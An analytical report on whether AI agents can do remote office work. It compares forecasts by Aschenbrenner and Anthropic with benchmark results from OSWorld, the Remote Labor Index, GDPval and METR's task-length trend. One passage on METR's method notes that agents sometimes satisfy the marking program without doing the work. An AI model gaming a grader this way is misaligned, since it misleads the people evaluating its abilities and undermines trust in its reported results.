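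Other developers published only partial scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on the subset of tasks that work without an internet connection, with a simulated time of about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. On the same subset, Steel.dev lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 70.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 69.2%, its best of three runs. None of these scores shows how many tasks the agent finished. The designers' own ranking does not supply that number for these models, because it had not changed since 25 June when Yutori checked it in September for its *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

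The published comparison of the newest models uses a different benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it reported that the model led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points in partial credit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The benchmark consists of professional assignments, and only about a third of its public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, so its scores can't extend the OSWorld 2.0 series.

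Readers can easily mistake a partial score for a completion rate. Simular Sai had a partial score of 73% but fully completed only 28% of tasks. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, took the 73% to mean that the agent could handle about three-quarters of tasks without human help. The two measures can also rank agents differently. Sai is ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 on partial score but behind it on full completion. Epoch AI plots only full completion and keeps the partial scores in a separate column of its data.

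### Did agents reach the milestone?

Agents overtook people on the first OSWorld at some point between December 2025 and April 2026. Their scores are good evidence that they can do a wide range of short, self-contained jobs in common software. The scores aren't evidence about work that lasts for hours, because the benchmark contains almost none. An average of 86% also doesn't show that a user can leave the agent alone, given how much results varied when Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues repeated the same tasks.

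The designers of OSWorld 2.0 deliberately chose situations that earlier benchmarks had neglected and that agents find difficult, and a small team wrote about 90% of the tasks. The results therefore don't estimate the share of office work that agents can do, or show that agents still can't use computers. Full completion is also a strict standard, since a careful employee might well make one mistake among 27 checkpoints in an expense claim.

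The strict standard doesn't explain everything. The designers also compared people and agents by partial score, which gives credit for incomplete work. Among the workflows that a skilled person can finish in under half an hour, agents had an average partial score above 70% on only 11%. The average covered five models, some of them much weaker than the best, but it suggests that agents had trouble with the content of the tasks as well as their length. Both versions of OSWorld run on Ubuntu desktops, but agents also have to work on other systems. OS-Omni, a benchmark announced on 27 November 2026, also covers Windows, macOS, phones and the web. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators found significant gaps between agents and people on long tasks.

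The two results are compatible because they concern different milestones. A forecast that agents would handle brief desktop errands by 2026 has come true, but a forecast that they would finish long office tasks unaided had not by September 2026, when even the agent with the highest published result left 58% of the workflows unfinished.

### The trouble with fitting a curve

OSWorld scores are a poor basis for long-range forecasts because they can't go above 100%. The best score by a plain model rose from 43.9% to 86.0% in the year to August 2026, or about 3.5 points a month. At that rate, a straight line would reach 100% in December 2026 and 128% in August 2027.

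Forecasters usually deal with this by fitting an S-shaped curve, such as the logistic:

s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here s is the score at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling. On this curve, the ratio s / (L − s) grows by the same factor every year. With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio for the best plain model grew almost eightfold, from 43.9/56.1, or 0.78, to 86.0/14.0, or 6.1. Another year at that rate would bring the ratio to about 48, equivalent to a score of 98%.

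If faulty tasks put the real ceiling at 92%, a logistic curve through the same two scores predicts 91.6% for August 2027. The two forecasts differ by six points entirely because of the assumption about faulty tasks. Forecasts based on earlier scores depend even more on the assumed ceiling, since scores far below the ceiling give almost no information about where it is.

Even a perfect forecast of OSWorld scores would leave open the important question of how long a task agents can do, because an agent that can do any two-minute task and one that can also do a week of office work would both score close to the maximum. A harder benchmark would distinguish the two agents but start a new series of scores. A line through the 20.6% and 41.7% scores on OSWorld 2.0 would reach 100% in March 2027, but those scores come from only two runs, with different tasks and grading.

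The ceiling on benchmark scores is less of a problem for predictions a few months ahead, like some of those in the 2025 scenario AI 2027, because scores have little time to level off. For longer forecasts, researchers have tried converting benchmark results into the length of task that an agent can complete, which has no upper limit.

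## The forecast of an AI remote worker by 2027

A forecaster can avoid the ceiling on benchmark scores by projecting the resources that go into AI, such as computing power, which has no such limit. *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a book-length series of essays by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, takes this approach. Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 companies would have something close to a "drop-in remote worker", which would join a company, learn how things are done there like a new employee, message colleagues, use the company's software, and work independently for weeks to finish a big project. He expected such systems to be able to do almost any remote job, including AI research.

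Anthropic published a similar forecast nine months later. Both forecasts cover much more than operating a desktop, but an agent would have to use a computer reliably to fulfil either.

### Adding up the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner compared the improvement from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 to a preschooler's growth into a bright high-school student. He estimated that effective compute would grow about as much again by the end of 2027 as it had between the two models, so he expected another improvement of similar size.

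He counted in orders of magnitude because they turn multiplication into addition. If training compute grows by a factor of 10^c and better algorithms contribute another factor of 10^a, effective compute grows by a factor of 10^(c+a).

He took his compute figures from Epoch AI, which estimated that training took about 4 × 10^21 operations for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. He based his estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on research into image recognition. Between 2012 and 2021, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet fell roughly threefold a year, or about half an order of magnitude. Estimates for language models were similar but less certain, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods.

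| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 "very likely", 3 plausible |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute (the sum) | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to remote worker |

The best guess of 5 orders of magnitude means a 100,000-fold increase, but his annual rates of half an order of magnitude from compute and half from algorithms add up to only 4 in four years, or a 10,000-fold increase. To reach 5, companies would have to build the computing clusters of $100 billion or more that he called plausible, or the count would have to start in 2022, when GPT-4 finished pretraining. The full range is wide, from a thousandfold increase to a millionfold one.

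His assumed rate of compute growth has held up well. Epoch AI later estimated that compute grows four- to fivefold a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude, which is slightly faster than the half an order of magnitude he assumed.

The trend came from pretraining, though, which Aschenbrenner knew was running short of text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, and a large public copy of the web held only about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He guessed that companies would get past this limit with reinforcement learning and text written by models. He cited the precedent of AlphaGo, a program that first imitated human games of Go and then became far stronger by playing against itself. He also admitted "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

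His forecast therefore assumed that a new training method would arrive in time to continue the old trend. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, three months later, so he was right about the direction of research.

### Where computer use comes in

The sum covers only base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. The claim about computer use also depends on "unhobbling", Aschenbrenner's word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools, memory or time to think. He called this the hardest source of progress to quantify and did not include it in the total.

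He had evidence that such changes matter. The GPT-4 base model scored 5% on a set of agent tasks from METR. OpenAI's released version, which had further training, scored 20%, and later training, tools and scaffolds raised the score to nearly 40% with the same base model. Epoch AI had estimated that techniques of this kind typically improved results on many benchmarks as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would.

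An AI remote worker would need background knowledge of the company, which Aschenbrenner expected models to get by reading its documents and messages in bulk. It would also need to think for much longer than GPT-4 could. He assumed that people think at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week of thought comes to 240,000 tokens. GPT-4 could think coherently for only hundreds of tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. Using millions would be an increase of about four orders of magnitude.

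He converted that gain into training compute using a result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play had the same effect as one order of magnitude more in training. If the same ratio held for language models, four orders of magnitude more thinking would be equivalent to about three more of training, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most office work.

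Aschenbrenner thought that letting models use a computer was perhaps the most straightforward change. He expected models that could see images to soon join video calls, send emails, read shared documents and use ordinary apps as a person does. He thought the complete remote worker might not need a base model much better than GPT-4.

Aschenbrenner was right about short desktop tasks, on which agents have since passed OSWorld's human baseline. He seems to have underestimated what else a remote worker needs, since agents that could operate the software still left most of OSWorld 2.0's longer workflows unfinished. He did warn that unhobbling might not go far enough and might produce expert chatbots rather than expert colleagues.

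### Anthropic's forecast and how to test it

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations on AI policy and announced that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such a system in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could use everything a remote worker can, including a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It would complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and ask for clarification when needed. A company could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

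In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written for Redwood Research in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt points out that Anthropic's wording varied. The announcement used "we expect", but the document sent to the White House said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei allowed in his essay that it might take much longer. Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. Greenblatt treated the forecast as a probability of about 50%.

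To make it testable, he listed what a system matching Amodei's description should be able to do:

- carry out AI research and development with essentially no human help, at least as fast as people would
- do nearly all the remote work in scientific research and development at any one company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to cover perhaps a quarter of such work in the United States

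Greenblatt would count the forecast as false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. A powerful system wouldn't have to be on sale by then, because Anthropic predicted only that it would exist. However, he expected strong public evidence to follow soon.

Greenblatt also worked out intermediate predictions, since Anthropic had published few. Amodei had predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, but Greenblatt judged that this hadn't come true and that it was a poor measure anyway. AI was already writing a large share of Anthropic's code in late 2025, while some of its employees reported working only 20% to 40% faster. Greenblatt therefore compressed the timeline of the AI 2027 scenario to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027.

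| Date | What Anthropic's forecast would require, in Greenblatt's reconstruction |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI usually completes engineering tasks that take a person a day; engineers work 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | AI usually completes two-week tasks; engineers work almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | AI usually completes tasks of many months; engineers work about 5 times as fast |
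| December 2026 | AI does essentially all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does essentially all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

The tasks in the table are a random sample of engineering work inside an AI company, and the person in the comparison is a competent engineer with no special knowledge of the task.

Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require progress far above the trend. METR's measurements pointed to a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and he guessed that the time horizon for actual work inside a company would be half that. He therefore expected agents in December 2026 to do roughly what the table requires for March.

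Several later steps also seemed slow to him. An AI that matches a decent engineer may need more than a year to match the best ones, and fixing its remaining weaknesses could take a lot of work. He estimated that if AI made engineers ten times as fast, overall AI progress might speed up by only about 70%. He also thought one to four years might pass between automating engineering and reaching powerful AI.

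The counterargument he took most seriously was that agents had barely been able to program 18 months earlier. A trend that short could easily change, especially if companies started training specifically for long tasks. He therefore gave some weight to the possibility of very fast progress during 2026, but argued that powerful AI by early 2027 would be unlikely even if AI had taken over all engineering by the end of 2026.

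### Projects from the freelance market

The Remote Labor Index is a fairly direct test of the idea of an AI remote worker, because it consists of work that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Scale AI reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

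An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver a finished product. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent managed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had managed 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

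Some of the rise probably came from a better setup. The testers ran the newer models in their makers' coding agents and added a tool for operating the screen. Each agent had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized its work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two, because Fable 5 costs more per token.

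Even the best agent's work often looked better than it was. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's design was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and the evaluators considered it unprofessional. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was untextured and misshapen.

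An evaluator has to open the 3D file to discover this, and AI judges often don't. The Center for AI Safety tested an automated judge that had agreed with human evaluators on older models. The judge estimated an automation rate of 17.9% for GPT-5.5, almost three times the rate human evaluators found. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track relative progress but not the absolute automation rate.

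The index also casts doubt on task length as a measure of a remote worker. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both described their future system partly by how many days or weeks it could work alone. But agents did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on projects that had taken people longer. The kind of work mattered more on these projects. Agents could finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly.

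The results don't rule out Aschenbrenner's date. In under eight months, the ratio of accepted to rejected projects rose roughly sevenfold, from 0.026 to 0.19. If it rose sevenfold in each of the next two eight-month periods, the automation rate would be about 58% in March 2027 and 91% in November 2027, shortly before his deadline. This calculation uses two scores from different set-ups, so it shows only that a very high score by then is possible.

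A high score would still not show that an AI can do a remote worker's job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expected AI systems to become more useful in practice as their scores on the Remote Labor Index and similar tests rose, but noted that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. A freelancer with a complete brief doesn't have to find out what the client wants or remember what colleagues agreed last month.

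### GDPval and Agents' Last Exam

Results on GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, are far more favourable. It covers knowledge work from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By the spring of 2026, GPT-5.4 did so in about 83%.

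Much of the contrast between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index comes from the different kinds of work they test. A model can produce a report or a spreadsheet largely through text and code, whereas many freelance projects require professional software for 3D design, video or sound. GDPval is therefore better evidence about the quality of finished documents than about computer use. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) adds a criticism that applies to GDPval and most other agent benchmarks: each task ends as soon as the agent reaches its goal. An employee also has to deal with the results of earlier decisions and keep track of work that depends on them.

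Agents' Last Exam is designed to combine professional work with automatic grading. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a group led from the University of California, Berkeley, asked more than 250 experts to contribute projects they had already completed, many of which took days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, though some of the tasks still await a final check. The researchers published only 150 tasks to make it harder for developers to train on the answers.

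The tasks were meant to be complete pieces of work rather than single operations. Applying a colour filter to a video was too small, for example, but moving a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race was suitable. The agent has to track the animal, cut it out, combine the images and match the colours. A program then compares the result with an expert's reference version or checks it against a list of measurable requirements. Most tasks combine graphical software with typed commands.

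In the first results, the strongest combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, passed fewer than half of the tasks in the easiest group and fewer than 10% in the hardest. The main agents' average pass rate on the hardest group was below 1%. Newer models do considerably better on the public tasks, which cover a range of difficulty. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists Claude Opus 5.5 with a pass rate of 38.2% and a partial score of 63.2%, and GPT-6 Astra with 34.2% and 59.3%.

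In these runs, Claude Opus 5.5 produced 25.9 million tokens over 147 tasks, or about 176,000 per task. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens per minute of human thought, that is about 29 hours of thinking, most of a working week. Not all of those tokens were reasoning, but models have covered roughly three of the four orders of magnitude between GPT-4's few minutes of thought and the months he hoped for. The agent still failed more than 60% of the tasks.

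### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's internal figures bear directly on the prediction of an automated AI researcher. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, the company estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

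The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's summary with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Finished unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
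| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Researchers may have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, which would raise the rate even with the same model. They may also have responded to better models by handing over harder work, in which case the figures would understate the improvement.

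Agents can also be very valuable without being able to work alone. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power. But TechRadar reported that the agents' finished work could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. People came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with an agent.

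These figures are far below the path Greenblatt worked out for Anthropic, on which agents would usually complete tasks of many months by September 2026. In October, OpenAI's agents finished only about a third of tasks lasting four to eight hours. They were slightly behind even Greenblatt's own expectation that agents would usually manage nearly a day's work by the end of the year. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's tasks aren't a random sample and Anthropic has published no equally detailed data on its own agents, but those differences can't easily explain a gap between hours and months.

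Anthropic's forecast has about seven months left under Greenblatt's test, and its chances look poor. The work data mainly concern autonomy and computer use, so they don't establish whether models have reached the intellectual level that Anthropic described. Aschenbrenner's forecast has until the end of 2027. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of an automated research "intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is later than Aschenbrenner's deadline.

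### Does more compute make AI more useful at work?

Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest where it infers useful work from effective compute. Researchers can measure how additional compute improves a model's ability to predict text, but this doesn't measure its usefulness to an employer. His comparison with schoolchildren hides the problem, because children get better at almost everything between preschool and high school, while AI improves very unevenly. A single figure for effective compute could not have predicted both of these results: GPT-5.4 equalled or beat experts in most GDPval comparisons, yet the newer GPT-5.5 produced acceptable work on only 6.3% of freelance projects.

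In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam similarly objects to forecasts that rely on benchmarks. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they tend to leave out the messier parts of a job.

Aschenbrenner had answered part of this objection in a footnote. He argued that extra compute improves more than text prediction, because benchmark performance also follows a steady trend when plotted the right way. OpenAI, for instance, had found a consistent trend in GPT-4's results on programming problems across six orders of magnitude of compute by plotting the average logarithm of the pass rate. On this scale, every tenfold increase in the pass rate is an equal step.

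An agent can follow a steady trend of that sort and still have almost no practical use. If its success rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, it has improved a hundredfold but still fails 99 times out of 100. Another hundredfold improvement would take it to 100%. Aschenbrenner's reply therefore explains how smooth progress could suddenly make an agent useful, but a forecaster can't use it to work out how much compute a particular job requires.

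Sun and colleagues explain the gap between benchmarks and work differently. They argue that progress tends to speed up once a field has a good test with checkable answers, as happened with ImageNet, and that finance, law and manufacturing have lacked such tests. If they are right, developers can turn compute into useful work fairly quickly wherever they can build realistic tasks and reliable checks. The date of a general remote worker would then depend on two factors that Aschenbrenner's calculation omits: how fast developers can build these tasks and checks for hundreds of occupations, and how much more compute reinforcement learning can use effectively.

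## METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

Aschenbrenner had to guess how much useful work a given amount of computing power would produce. METR avoided that guess by testing agents on the work itself. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the best agents' 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent can complete half the time.

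Forecasters liked this measure because, unlike an OSWorld score, it has no maximum. METR also thought task length captured what made tasks hard for agents, which seemed to fail more often because they couldn't carry out a long enough series of actions than because they lacked knowledge.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as answering a factual question about a programming language, take a person a few seconds. One of the harder tasks, described by Lee, is to write code for graphics chips that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies, which takes a programmer about eight hours. Each task has complete instructions and a program that scores the result.

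METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Each agent makes six independent attempts at every task, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers check suspicious successes, because an agent can sometimes satisfy the marking program without doing the work.

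For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a person needs and p is the agent's chance of success, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success, the left side of the equation is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

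Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and 20% of tasks that take four hours. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, while task length doubles four times. Each doubling therefore halves the odds, which makes β about 0.69. The odds are even after two doublings from 15 minutes, so the 50% horizon is one hour. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and predicts 11% success on eight-hour tasks.

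If the agent had completed 30% of the four-hour tasks instead of 20%, the curve would be less steep and would cross 50% at about 84 minutes, making the horizon 40% longer. METR's fits use about a thousand attempts at tasks of many lengths, so a single group of tasks usually affects the horizon less than in this example.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and individual tasks can differ widely from it. When METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each project, so a "two-hour task" is closer to two hours for a new employee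 than for someone who already knows the code.

### From a trend to a date

If the horizon doubles every d months, the time until it reaches a target is:

months needed = d × log₂(target / present horizon)

Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour working week requires log₂(40), or about 5.3, doublings. That takes 37 months with a seven-month doubling time and 21 months with a four-month one.

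When METR published its forecast, it estimated the length of tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, could complete at 56 minutes, with a 95% interval from 28 to 94 minutes. METR predicted that if the trend continued for another two to four years, general-purpose agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks, and that if it continued to the end of the decade, they could carry out month-long projects.

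METR argued that even large measurement errors would change such dates relatively little. If its horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the dates would move by log₂(10), or 3.3 doublings, about two years at one doubling every seven months. Errors in the doubling rate matter more. METR was fairly confident only that the horizon doubled between one and four times a year, and at those rates going from one hour to 40 would take between 16 months and more than five years.

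Some evidence in March 2025 already suggested that the doubling time was shorter than seven months. When METR fitted the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025, the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks was about two and a half years earlier. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems, the doubling time was under three months.

METR suspected that part of the difference on SWE-bench arose because people's estimates of task times left out the time needed to get to know the code. If that takes 20 minutes, a 10-minute repair becomes a 30-minute task on METR's definition, while a five-hour repair becomes a task of five hours and 20 minutes. An agent that advances from the short repair to the long one has then improved 30-fold by the original estimates but about 11-fold on METR's definition.

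### The faster trend since 2023

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The table gives 50% horizons with 95% intervals. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is the one Lee reported in April 2026. The others are METR's figures from January, before it corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March.

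| Model | Released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes (28 to 94) | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes (48 to 165) | 121 minutes (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21.1) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) |
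| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not measured | about 12 hours (5 to 66) |

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days (129 to 211) on the original tasks to 131 days (107 to 161) on the new ones. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will write their own software instead of buying it, reports almost the same doubling time for the period since 2023, 129 days, based on METR's October data.

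In two years, the horizon would grow 13-fold if it doubled every 196 days, 48-fold if every 131 days and nearly 300-fold if every 89 days.

The revision contributed to the apparent speed-up. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It also changed the software it used to run the agents, but that had a much smaller effect. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR uses.

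Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of the method, warned in a note for METR that readers were overstating its precision. Kwa had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. Kwa considered the slope the important result, because horizons that range from seconds to hours can show a rate of growth even when each one is imprecise.

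### Why figures above 16 hours are unreliable

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, and it had very few long ones. The hardest took people about 30 hours, according to Lee. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

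When a test has few long tasks, the result on one of them can more than double an agent's measured horizon. Suppose an agent completes 80% of four-hour tasks, and the only longer tasks are eight that take 16 hours each. If it completes four of the eight, its horizon is 16 hours. A curve through the two success rates crosses 50% at about 36 hours if it completes five, and at about 11 hours if it completes three. The upward error is larger because there are no harder tasks to constrain the curve beyond 16 hours.

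METR's staff described the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the model's estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The jump from about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 to 12 for Opus 4.6 in two months looked like a sudden acceleration, but the interval of 5 to 66 hours was too wide to confirm it.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that even the enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated. Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubted that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to do it. Mythos Preview remained the most recent model on the chart for about six months.

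Kinniment and colleagues resumed the measurements in November 2026 with a new set of tasks. Newsroom America reported that some of these would take people far longer than any in the old set. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

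The new tasks extend the range of horizons that can be measured, but most of their human times are estimates. If the estimators overstated the longest tasks by a factor of two, a measured horizon of 40 hours would really be 20, and agents would reach 40 about 3.6 months later than measured. An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would also change the slope of the trend. Tom Cunningham of METR had raised this concern about the older task set, where a consistent error in the times for long tasks could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

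### Is every tenfold increase equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve, f, which is the same for every system:

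log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂(t))

The curve f may bend but can't go down. Nguyen and Fithian found that it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. If difficulty rose evenly with each doubling of task length, f would be straight throughout.

As a result, raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Under METR's formula, the agent in the earlier example always has a tenth of the odds of success on a task ten times as long. But in METR's results, 30-minute tasks were only slightly harder for AI systems than 3-minute ones.

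To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, the researchers grouped similar tasks into 79 families, fitted their models to four-fifths of the families, and predicted the results on the rest. They repeated this until they had predicted every family. Both of their models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of which date from the GPT-4 period. Some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, all the methods gave nearly the same results.

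One of the models also accounts for how repeated attempts at a task tend to turn out alike. If attempts were independent, as the straight-line version assumes, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Ten attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks.

In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge METR's main finding of exponential growth, and their models don't use release dates. When they plotted each system's ability, α, without converting it into minutes, the rescaled plot was almost identical to METR's chart (R² = 0.996). METR's numbers may therefore track ability well even where their labels in minutes are misleading.

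The flat stretch affects the trend since 2023, which starts with GPT-4 at about four minutes, so some of the growth that followed was easier than it looked. But it can't explain the speed of progress after February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months, and the straight line fits well over that whole range.

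Forecasts face a larger risk from tasks longer than those in the old set. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty rises slowly between week-long and month-long tasks, the horizon could rise sharply with little improvement in the models, but if it rises steeply, the horizon could stall while the models continue to improve. Nguyen and Fithian also assumed that METR's tasks represent real work and that human time means the same thing for all of them, so their reanalysis does not address doubts about either assumption.

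### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters can get around the shortage of long tasks by combining results from many existing benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Epoch AI found that progress had sped up with reasoning models, does this with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score = σ(a(C − D))

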